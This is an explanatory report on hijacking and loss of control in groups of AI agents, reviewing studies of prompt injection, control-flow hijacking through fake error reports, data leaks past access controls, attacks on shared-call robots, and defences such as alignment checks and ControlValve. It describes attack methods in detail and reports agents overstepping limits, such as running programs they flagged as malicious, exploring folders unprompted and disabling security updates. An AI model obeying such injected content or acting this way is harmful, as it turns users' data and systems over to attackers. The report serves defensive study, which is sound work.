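# Hijacking and loss of control in groups of AI agents

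## How groups of AI agents are run and where an attacker can enter

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. It takes an action, checks the result and picks the next action until the task seems finished. In a group of agents, also called a multi-agent system, the agents work on a job together by passing each other tasks and results. Developers combine agents because one model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and because several can search at the same time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a group of its 2025 models beat a single one by 90.2% on an internal research test, but that multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

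Groups of agents also bring dangers that a single agent does not. An attacker can take over how the agents are coordinated, so that agents that each behave normally end up doing the attacker's work. A group can form with no central authority over it. Hostile instructions or rogue agents can spread through the group. Much of this depends on what the agents accept without checking, which is easiest to see in a job that nobody is attacking.

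### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a folder of sixty files. The request goes to the *orchestrator*, the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and uses their reports to decide what to do next. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator first works out a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the software cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The orchestrator for the folder could do the same, then create four workers and give each fifteen files.

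Handing over work in this way is called *delegation*. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. When the orchestrator sent only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The workers open their files, write their summaries and report back to the orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data in such a report, here the summaries, from the metadata, which includes error messages, progress notes and lines such as "fourteen files done, one unreadable". The orchestrator uses the metadata to revise its plan. It might send the unreadable file to an agent that can convert scanned pages, or ask a worker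 to redo a thin summary. Once nothing is missing, it merges the summaries and answers the user.

The orchestrator has not opened any of the files itself. It treats one as unreadable because a worker reported that it was, and that report may be based only on a message that appeared when the worker tried to open the file. For harmless jobs, relying on reports is a strength because the group can recover from errors that nobody foresaw. But anyone who can influence a status report can also influence what happens next. Attackers can use this for control-flow hijacking, which changes which agent the system calls, in what order and for what task.

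### Why a model can mistake content for a command

A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request, a web page and another agent's report as one sequence of tokens. Some of these deserve more trust than others, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that they all pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

*Prompt injection* means giving a model hostile instructions that it follows as if they came from its user. In *direct* injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In *indirect* injection, they arrive in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the user can then be an innocent victim, unaware that a third party has put anything in front of the model. David C, a technical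 director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), which warns security staff against likening the two attacks. A recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases. For years attackers typed commands in SQL, a database language, into web forms that asked for a name or an address, and the database executed them. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text, so the text can never become part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this solution does not carry over to language models. Natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets software tell code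 from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers label each passage of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and train models to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, they found that the model was going by how the text sounded. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the original labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text.

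The same confusion predicts real failures. Ye and colleagues measured the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. It was 2% where the internal confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That result alone shows only a correlation, but when they reworded another set of attacks to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so style is very likely a cause.

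Injected instructions do not always work. In the same study, most models obeyed a plain command planted in a web page in only 0–2% of runs, although one small model obeyed in 26%. Training has evidently made crude attacks less effective, but it does not guarantee protection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in designs that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space without an enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), on the company's browser agent, likewise says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

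### The confused deputy and least privilege

A *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. A hotel receptionist, who can make a key for any room, can be tricked in the same way by a man who gives a guest's name and room number and says he has lost his card. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a program that overwrote a company's billing records because a user had named the billing file as the place for its output. Hardy explained that the program held authority from two sources, its own permissions and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

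An agent that reads email is in much the same position, and it also cannot reliably tell whose words it is acting on. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should therefore limit what a confused one can do. He favours a rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent that reads a stranger's email, for example, could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

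This is a strict version of *least privilege*, the long-standing principle of giving each agent only the access its current task requires. A worker in the folder example needs to read fifteen files, but doesn't need to send email or run code.

A trusted agent can itself become a "confused deputy", tricked into using its authority for an attacker. Triedman and colleagues describe how a worker agent that has read hostile content passes the attacker's request to the agents above it, where it looks like the worker's own trusted output. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical but plausible example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and over time other agents come to rely on its output.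 An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

Least privilege limits the damage a deceived agent can do more than it prevents the deception. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They restricted each agent to the tools its role needed and enforced the limits in the surrounding software. These limits blocked every attempt in their tests to gain extra privileges, but indirect injection still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%.

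### Who can see the task, and who can stop it

The simplest way to run a group is to have every worker report to one orchestrator. The orchestrator has the plan and all the reports, so it comes closest to seeing the whole task, but each worker reads its material in a separate working text and returns only its findings. The human operator sees only what the software shows. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for instance, lists every background session and its state on one screen. Groth (2026), a Mac app developer, describes a home-made version in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*. He gave each project an orchestrator that builds nothing itself and opens a visible conversation for each piece of work. For a while, the conversation titles carried coloured marks showing whether the work was ready for his decision, needed his input or was stuck. In two weeks his agents made more changes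 to one app than he had made in five years, and he now calls himself the bottleneck.

Such a group is fairly easy to stop in principle, because the operator can shut down the orchestrator and its workers, and the orchestrator can withhold the next task. But the orchestrator in Anthropic's 2025 research system had to wait for its workers to finish and could not steer them while they worked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that agents can create sub-agents and extend chains of delegation in ways that operators do not always see.

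Agents can also work in a chain or network. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next in a fixed order. For example, one agent reads the folder, another summarises it, and a third checks the summary. In a network, agents talk among themselves. Anthropic says that teammates in Claude Code's "agent teams" message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list. No agent has to see the whole task. Only the operator can see all of it, by piecing together every agent's logs, and this may be hard. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and the fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. An operator who runs all the agents can still shut them all down. Shutting down only one is less effective, because the others go on working from the messages it has already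 sent.

The third arrangement is an open, or *decentralised*, group, in which agents influence each other but no single party can direct, check and stop them all. An example is a public website where agents with many different owners read and post. Each owner can watch and stop only their own agent. The website's operator can read the posts and close the site, but can't control the agents, which may meet again elsewhere. The agents may not share a single task, and if they do, nobody sees all of it.

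A network and a decentralised group may have identical patterns of messages, but they differ in how they are controlled. If two companies connect their agents and neither can stop the other's agents, they have formed a decentralised group. Even a single operator can lose part of its control if its agents find a way to communicate without its knowledge.

### Where hostile instructions get in

User input is the most obvious entry point. Attacks through it exploit the misplaced trust that whoever is typing has the right to ask. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on a company's machines. An employee from outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to and nothing checks who is asking.

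The content an agent reads gives attackers a much larger opening. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. In its example, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains instructions to forward tax documents to the attacker. An agent that follows those instructions treats them as if they came from its user. Tool descriptions are also an opening, since agents read them to choose tools.

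Agents also wrongly treat messages from other agents as already checked. Filters at the edge of a system check only what comes in from outside, so they miss internal messages. Paul and Nandy measured attacks through all three routes on their six-agent system, whose only defence was written warnings to the agents against unauthorised requests. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time through user input, 43% through content returned by tools, and 31% through messages between agents. These percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because the models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) have long been superseded and the figure for each attack is the worst result of the three. The ordering is more believable, because agents that do research have to take in large amounts of outside text, where an instruction can go unnoticed.

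Agents also exchange information through shared storage, such as a folder, database, code repository, or task list. One agent writes something that another reads, perhaps days later, and the second agent may assume that anything in the team's own folder came from the team.

A *memory file* is a file that an agent can edit and that the software loads into the agent's instructions in later sessions. It usually holds a user's preferences or the state of a long project. If hostile text gets into the file, text that the agent first read as content becomes part of its instructions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a software-security non-profit, treats memory poisoning as a separate risk because it changes an agent's behaviour long after the agent first read the hostile text.

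### Rogue agents, and what it is that spreads

A *rogue agent* is one that acts outside what its operator authorised. An attacker may have hijacked it, by injection or with stolen credentials. It may also be pursuing an unintended goal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent whose job is to keep a system running without interruption, and which turns off security updates because they require a restart. Or the agent may malfunction, with no attacker involved and no goal behind its behaviour. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes created fifty workers for a simple question, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

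Official usage is narrower and inconsistent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre puts only compromised agents under its heading "Rogue agents", while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the same words for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The broad sense is more useful to an operator, who may see an agent deleting files before knowing why. The repair depends on the cause. Removing a hostile email may free a hijacked agent if nothing has reached its memory file. It will not help an agent whose own goal is the problem, and a fresh copy of that agent may well behave the same way. One cause can also lead to another. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a coordination fault overloads a group and its agents begin to accept invented results as true. One of them then picks a malicious tool that compromises a neighbouring agent.

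Trouble can spread from agent to agent as an instruction or a program. A *self-copying instruction* is an injected instruction that makes an agent reproduce it where other agents will read it, for example in an outgoing email. Only the text moves, and each agent stays on its own computer with its own model and permissions. If an agent reads the text but doesn't obey it, the instruction spreads no further through that agent. Whether the outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects.

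A worm is a program that spreads by getting itself running on other computers, which requires a flaw in their software or a stolen password. Those computers don't need to be running an agent. An AI worm may bring its own model along or call one over the network, and it keeps running after the machine that sent it has shut down. An attack can combine a worm with an injected instruction, which may tell an agent to download and run the worm. To remove an injected instruction, operators have to find every copy of the text in mailboxes, documents and memory files, whereas a worm has to be removed from every computer it has reached, including those whose owners have never used an agent.

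## Taking over the orchestrator with a false report

In the folder example, the orchestrator treated one file as unreadable because a worker had reported an error. Suppose the worker was functioning properly but had repeated a fake error message that an attacker had written into the file. The orchestrator would then change its plan to deal with a nonexistent fault, and the attacker would have influenced which agent acted next. Triedman and colleagues built a working attack based on this principle in March 2025 and called it control-flow hijacking.

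The attack begins when an agent with few powers, such as one that only reads files or web pages, opens hostile content containing a fake error message, which says that the file needs a different kind of agent. The reading agent passes this on, as it should with a real error. The orchestrator accepts the report as fact, revises its plan and gives the next step to an agent that can run code, which then runs the attacker's program on the user's computer. Each agent does roughly what its developers intended, but the orchestrator is wrong to trust the report as the reading agent's own account of what happened, because the attacker wrote part of it.

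Triedman and colleagues define the attack using the *action trace*, the ordered list of which agent did what and which output led to the next action. An input hijacks the control flow if, after an agent processes it, the rest of the trace consists of actions the attacker chose. A web page that only puts a false sentence into a summary does not meet this definition, because the system's next steps stay the same.

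### The experiments of 2025

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, with settings as close to the defaults as possible. They tried three AutoGen methods for choosing the next agent: an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task (Magentic-One), an orchestrator that keeps no such record (Selector), and a round robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only the two OpenAI models worked with CrewAI.

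The user in these tests asked only to see a file or a web page. The hostile content was a text file, a web page, a screenshot of a web page or a video. The researchers wrote three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each variant ten times. The attacker's program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. To count successful attacks safely, the researchers altered the code-running agent to leave a mark in a file instead of running the program.

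In the main test, a web page led the agents to download a hostile file. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded 45–64% of the time, depending on the framework and orchestrator. The rates for single models, each from 60 runs, vary far more:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
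| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The published averages for AutoGen look like a mistake. They are 58%, 64% and 58%, but the three AutoGen rows above give averages of 67%, 70% and 77%. The published figures match the single-model rates for local files, so the paper probably swapped the two sets. If so, the range for web pages is closer to 49–77%, and the attack worked better than the paper's headline result suggests.

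Other kinds of content gave lower or more erratic results. When one web page held both the false message and the program, AutoGen's groups ran the program in only 19–22% of attempts. A screenshot of a page, with no text for software to read, worked in 27–36%. Against MetaGPT running GPT-4o, the web page worked 90% of the time but a local file only 8%. Nothing in MetaGPT's design obviously explains that gap, which is a reason not to treat any single figure as a measure of a framework's security. AutoGen's weakness is not limited to one set of attack texts, though. *ACIArena* (2026), a later benchmark, recorded a 93% success rate for hijacking attempts on an AutoGen group doing coding tasks.

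Many developers run agents inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, to limit the damage a hostile program can do outside it. The agents still need the user's data inside the container, so Triedman and colleagues also tried to make CrewAI agents compile a profile of the user and send it to the attacker. This worked in 3–27% of attempts through a web page and 23–65% through a local file. These rates are lower, probably because stealing data takes more steps than running one program. The attack worked better when the orchestrator was GPT-4o than when it was the weaker GPT-4o-mini, since a more capable orchestrator follows long plans more reliably, including an attacker's.

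The table's most surprising result is that the round robin was at least as vulnerable as the other arrangements, even though its orchestrator cannot choose the next agent. Each agent could see part of what the earlier ones had done, and the code-running agent still got its turn. Defences that restrict the order of agent calls therefore also have to restrict what each call may do.

### Why resistant agents still did harm

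When Triedman and colleagues replaced the false error with three well-known prompt injection texts, the attack succeeded on the same groups only 0–1% of the time. The OpenAI models also rarely ran the program when the user asked for it directly. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, while GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of the time and ran it in 6% of attempts. Yet groups using GPT-4o ran the same program in 58–90% of attempts when the attack came from the hostile web page. The Gemini results are less striking, because those models never refused and ran the program on about 40% of direct requests.

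One likely reason is that a false error does not conflict with the user's task. A typical injection is an instruction for the agent to abandon its task, which developers train models to ignore. A false error appears to offer a way to finish the task, so an agent trying to show the user the file has a reason to act on it.

The handover also makes the attacker's message look like a worker's own report. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested trust between agents in isolation. One agent asked another to run a malicious program, with no injection, and every model tested complied. Those models are well over a year old, but the problem persists. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave models an identically worded false report by two routes. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated, and in 18 of 39 when it arrived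 as a message from a fellow agent.

An agent that refuses cannot stop the others. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the program run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything harmful. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program itself, with a note that it was dangerous and nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. One CrewAI orchestrator decided that running the file might be unsafe and that it would read it safely instead. It tried this on a dummy file, noticed that the dummy was not what the user had asked for, went back to the real file and ran it. Triedman and colleagues give no rate for such cases, but they follow from the design, because an orchestrator's job is to find another way when a step fails, and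 a refusal looks like a failed step.

One AutoGen group was hijacked without any trick. The user had asked about a harmless file in a folder that also contained hostile ones. After describing it, the group kept exploring the folder unprompted, found a hostile file and ran it.

These experiments compare the effects of a false error and older injection texts on groups of agents. They do not show how a single agent with the same tools would have responded to the false error, so they cannot show that the attack worked because its target was a group.

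### The same attacks on one agent and on a group

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) makes that comparison using two versions of a web assistant with the same tools. In one version, a single agent did everything. In the other, a dispatcher passed tasks to five specialists, and a separate agent handled the user's passwords. Malla and Siby ran each attack 36 times on each version with each of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A third of the runs included security warnings in the agents' instructions, and another third included an extra planning step.

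The first attack was an email with a link to a fake Amazon login page. GPT-5.4 usually withheld the user's password when it worked alone, giving it away in 11% of runs, but it gave the password away in 69% of runs when it worked as a group. In the group, the shopping agent saw the login page and asked the password agent for the Amazon details, which the password agent supplied without checking the site's address. The other three models gave the password away in 92–100% of runs, whether they worked alone or as a group.

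The second attack is closer to the one from 2025. A shop's checkout page returned an error, and a planted forum post offered a "fix" that sent the attacker the codes that keep the user logged in. Here the group did worse with three of the four models:

| Model | One agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

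With 36 runs in each cell, the gap for GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, but the gap for Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be. Malla and Siby read the logs and found that most unsuccessful attacks on the GPT groups failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, so the reversal for GPT-5.2 did not come from vigilance. The test also favored the attacker, because the user had told the assistant to look online for fixes and apply them.

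A third attack requires at least two agents. Two hostile pages led two agents to hand a task back and forth until the software crashed. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 never fell into the loop, and it warned the user in 92% of runs. The GPT groups never warned the user, who would have seen only an unexplained crash.

### Leaking data past an access control

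*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary access controls would contain this kind of attack on an orchestrator with two workers. One worker, the query agent, turned questions into database queries, and the other sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The software let the query agent see the private table only when the person asking had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers from it, however they worded the request.

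The attacker instead waits for somebody who has permission. The attacker plants an instruction in a text field of the public table. Later, an authorised employee asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, and the query agent reads the instruction along with the answer. It fetches the private numbers and reports to the orchestrator that they must be sent to a certain address. The orchestrator then tells the email agent to send them. The query agent is a confused deputy, because it uses the employee's permission on behalf of the attacker. Unlike the false error of 2025, this attack takes over the orchestrator only after an ordinary injection has succeeded at the first step.

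Naik and colleagues wrote ten such instructions, each in two versions, one that named the private table and one that assumed no inside knowledge. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They calculated the expected number of questions per leak by dividing the total number of runs by the number of runs that leaked the numbers, then rounding up. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once every 4–9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 9–20 and GPT-4.1 once every 17–56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Keeping the database's layout secret gave little protection, and the size of the database made no consistent difference.

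Naik and colleagues calculate that even if only one question in 500 causes a leak, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes each person asks one question a day and counts every question, when only those from authorised employees that also bring up the poisoned record give the attacker a chance. The researchers also left out how the attacker gets the text into the database, although they suggest it could arrive in a customer complaint that the company's software files automatically.

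Naik and colleagues also compared a group with a single agent. They changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table, which the query agent could do without the email agent. With no inside knowledge, the attacker needed 167–250 questions per leak when GPT-4.1 ran the query agent alone, and 42–63 when an orchestrator stood between the agent and the user. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing as a lone agent but leaked once every 78–500 questions under an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often under an orchestrator. Sonnet 4 therefore leaked nothing in the main test partly because of the particular attack used there. They suspect its training had made it cautious with suspicious email addresses.

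In tests that mixed models, robust workers protected the system better than a robust orchestrator. With the robust Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and the vulnerable GPT-4.1-mini as its workers, the system leaked once every 6–16 questions, not much better than GPT-4.1-mini on its own. The workers rephrased the attacker's instruction in their reports, and Sonnet 4 failed to detect it in the new wording. With the roles reversed, four of the six test conditions produced no leak, and the worst produced one every 84 questions. A company that uses its best model as orchestrator and cheaper, weaker models as workers therefore exposes the weaker models directly to hostile text.

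### Fourteen ways into a six-agent system

A false report is only one way to misuse the messages that agents in a group send each other. Paul and Nandy, whose six-agent system for financial documents appears earlier in this report, sorted 14 types of attack into four categories and wrote 50 attack texts for each type.

- **Direct injection**, through the user's input, has three types.
- **Indirect injection**, through what tools return, has four types.
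- **Injection between agents**, with its overall success rate of 31%, has four types. A compromised agent can put instructions in its output (36%), imitate the format of a system message (34%), flood the receiver with text until its own instructions drop out of view (28%), or request work from agents outside the planned chain (26%).
- **Cascading injection** turns the orchestrator's own decisions against the system. It has three types and succeeded 28% of the time. The attack can send a task to the wrong agent (32%), corrupt the merging of results (28%), or keep the orchestrator from ending a compromised job (24%).

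Control-flow hijacking, as Triedman and colleagues define it, covers three attack types from the last two categories: requests outside the planned chain, misdirected tasks and jobs that will not end. These succeeded in 24–32% of attempts, well below the rates from 2025, but the two studies are hard to compare. Paul and Nandy counted any action outside an agent's role as a success, a much lower bar than running a hostile program, and they reworked attack texts that failed in early rounds. The taxonomy will probably stay useful longer than the percentages. An operator who filters user input and web pages covers only half of its 14 attack types.

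### Robots that share one model call

In Triedman and colleagues' groups, hostile text spreads through messages. It can also spread when one model chooses actions for several agents at once. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked a system that steers two or three simulated robots around a kitchen. In its standard form, GPT-4o-mini receives every robot's observations in a single call and writes each robot's next action. The attack simulates a notice in the kitchen that one robot sees, for instance one claiming that the mug and the egg are contaminated and need breaking. The simulated robots cannot read signs, so the researchers added the text directly to that robot's observations, whereas a real camera would miss some of it.

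When only the first of two robots saw the notice, the second still joined in breaking things in all five runs, although nothing in its own observations mentioned the notice. The second robot did more of the breaking than the first, which mostly carried on putting food in the fridge. Across all the multi-robot attacks, the team finished both its own job and the attacker's in 13 of 30 runs. In those runs, an operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

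The effect spread only from earlier robots to later ones. When only the second robot saw the notice, the first never took part, and in teams of three the last robot affected neither of the others. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reads the hostile text. That cannot be quite right for a single call, because the model has all the observations before it writes any action. Perhaps it tends to give the extra work to robots further down the list. The researchers' advice to put robots that handle untrusted input last may still be sound, but nobody has explained the pattern it is based on.

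Separate model calls helped a good deal when only the first robot saw the notice. The researchers gave each robot its own call, containing only its own observations, while the plan and the memory stayed shared. The second robot took part in the attack in three of five runs with the shared call and in none of five with separate calls. The team's attack success, meaning the share of the attacker's goals completed, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, or one broken object out of two on average. The remaining success came from the first robot, which still obeyed the notice. When both robots saw the notice, separate calls made no difference to the second robot's behavior.

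Counting an earlier batch in which it joined in all five times, the second robot joined in on eight of ten runs with the shared call and none of five with separate calls. The later batch's three runs against none could be luck, but the combined difference is much harder to put down to chance. There is also a clear mechanism, since separating the calls keeps the hostile text out of the second robot's call. Hostile claims can still reach the second robot through the shared memory. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote a notice that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food the second robot was carrying. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs, appeared in the second robot's stated reasons in four, and changed what it did in one.

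All 252 runs used one small model in one virtual kitchen. The attack also worked less well when its goal was harder. In tests with a single robot, a notice telling it to shut a knife in the microwave led it to complete on average 15% of the four steps required, compared with 63% for breaking two objects. The study supports separating the calls, but it is weak evidence of how often real robots would obey a notice on the wall.

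### What training against injection changes

Most of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and developers have since trained their models intensively to resist prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 as even more robust on an external benchmark of indirect injection. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sol failed a direct-injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5.

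New models can still be vulnerable to attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured indirect attacks on models from about the same period and found success rates of 66% against GPT-5.2 and 58% against GPT-5.4, both running on OpenAI's own agent software, but 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 running on Anthropic's.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model obeys an instruction that it should ignore. In the 2025 experiments, that kind of attack had already failed almost completely, but the false report succeeded. Wang and Mannby come closest to answering whether the new training also stops false reports. In November 2026 they tested two widely used coding products, Claude Code with Opus 5 as orchestrator and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to answer 180 questions about invented facts using a folder of documents in which the researchers had planted forgeries. The true record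 was still in the folder, and every forgery had two signs that it was false: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that all genuine records had.

An explicit instruction hidden in the documents failed in every system tested, but forged facts worked more often. When Opus 5 read the folder itself, a false note from a supposed senior archivist misled it once in 180 questions. When it had to delegate the reading to the cheaper Haiku 4.5, the same note misled the system 20 times. With a set of five forgeries, delegating raised the number from one to 75. In Codex, the archivist's note never misled GPT-5.6 Sol when it read alone, but misled it 44 times when it relied on the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra. When the worker was as strong as the orchestrator, the note never misled Claude Code and misled Codex only once.

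The paper's title overstates its results. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 fell for the five forgeries 136 times, so Opus 5 still caught many of its worker's mistakes. Even without delegation, a forged correction notice misled GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, on 172 of 180 questions. Delegating to a weaker model does harm when the orchestrator would have spotted the forgery itself but the weaker model misses it.

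The set-up also made checking difficult. Wang and Mannby removed the orchestrator's file tools in Claude Code, and in Codex they told it to delegate. In a smaller test of 40 questions, forgeries misled the system 15 times. Telling the orchestrator to read the original record itself reduced this to zero, and just warning that the documents might be unreliable reduced it to one. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search. The harm was a wrong answer to a two-option question, which is much less serious than running a stranger's program.

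None of these studies repeats the 2025 attack on models as recent as Opus 5. Better training has made crude versions of the attack much harder, so an orchestrator using such a model probably wouldn't run an unknown program just because of an odd error message. It is less likely to question an ordinary-looking false statement from its own worker, especially if the worker is a cheaper model and the orchestrator can't see the original evidence to judge it for itself.

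### Designing for an agent that has already been fooled

The security firm Trail of Bits built a set of demonstration attacks to draw lessons for developers. Its first advice, in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, is to ask whether the job needs a group of agents at all, since a fixed workflow with a little agent behaviour is often enough and easier to secure.

Developers who do need a group of agents should assume that any of them may be compromised and ensure that no single one can bring down the system. An agent with strong powers should not act on a weaker agent's output until something has checked it. In the 2025 attack, that would have meant a check between the agent that reads the web and the agent that runs code. Trail of Bits also advises against cycles, in which one agent's output comes back to it through another. If one agent writes web pages that a second agent reads,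 and the second can ask the first to run code, a small compromise can keep growing and be noticed only much later.

A filter attached to the agent that reads the web can miss hostile text that comes from a user, a memory file or another agent. Asking an agent whether its input is safe doesn't solve this, because a deceived agent may well answer yes. Trail of Bits therefore proposes putting the controls in the software that connects the agents. Each message would carry a record of where its contents came from, and ordinary code, without a language model, would stop requests that began on a web page from reaching an agent that can run programs.

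## Checking messages or fixing the permitted steps

To stop false reports from steering a group of agents, a developer can have a model check whether each message between agents serves the user's goal. The developer can instead decide which agents the orchestrator may call, and in what order, before any agent reads outside content. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) argues that message checks are too weak on their own and proposes ControlValve, a system that fixes the permitted calls in advance. Three of ControlValve's four designers had also built the original hijacking attack.

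### Judging each message against the user's goal

In an *alignment check*, a model judges whether an agent's next step still serves the user's original request. A widely discussed example is part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of guardrails that Meta released in April 2025 and uses in its own products. Its alignment check inspects an agent's reasoning, and its other two components detect known styles of attack text and scan for insecure code (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025).

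Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an agent planning a beach holiday that reads a travel site where an attacker has planted instructions. If the detector misses them, the agent may start summarising the user's past conversations to send to the attacker. The alignment check should then halt the agent before it sends anything, because summarising those conversations has nothing to do with planning a holiday.

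According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, LlamaFirewall as a whole cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on single agents. On Meta's own data, the alignment check caught 83% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of harmless cases. False alarms could be a bigger problem in a group because its agents exchange many messages. If the check wrongly stopped 2.5% of messages at random, it would interrupt about 64% of harmless forty-message jobs.

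Jha and colleagues found that control-flow hijacking can defeat such checks even when an advanced model does the judging. They blame the standard the model has to apply, which is whether a call is "related to" the user's goal and "likely to further" it. A great many calls meet that standard. For example, if an orchestrator is summarising a folder and gets a report that one file won't open, calling an agent that can run code to open it is related to the goal. The checker also has only part of the context. If it is given the report but not the file, it can't tell whether the error is real.

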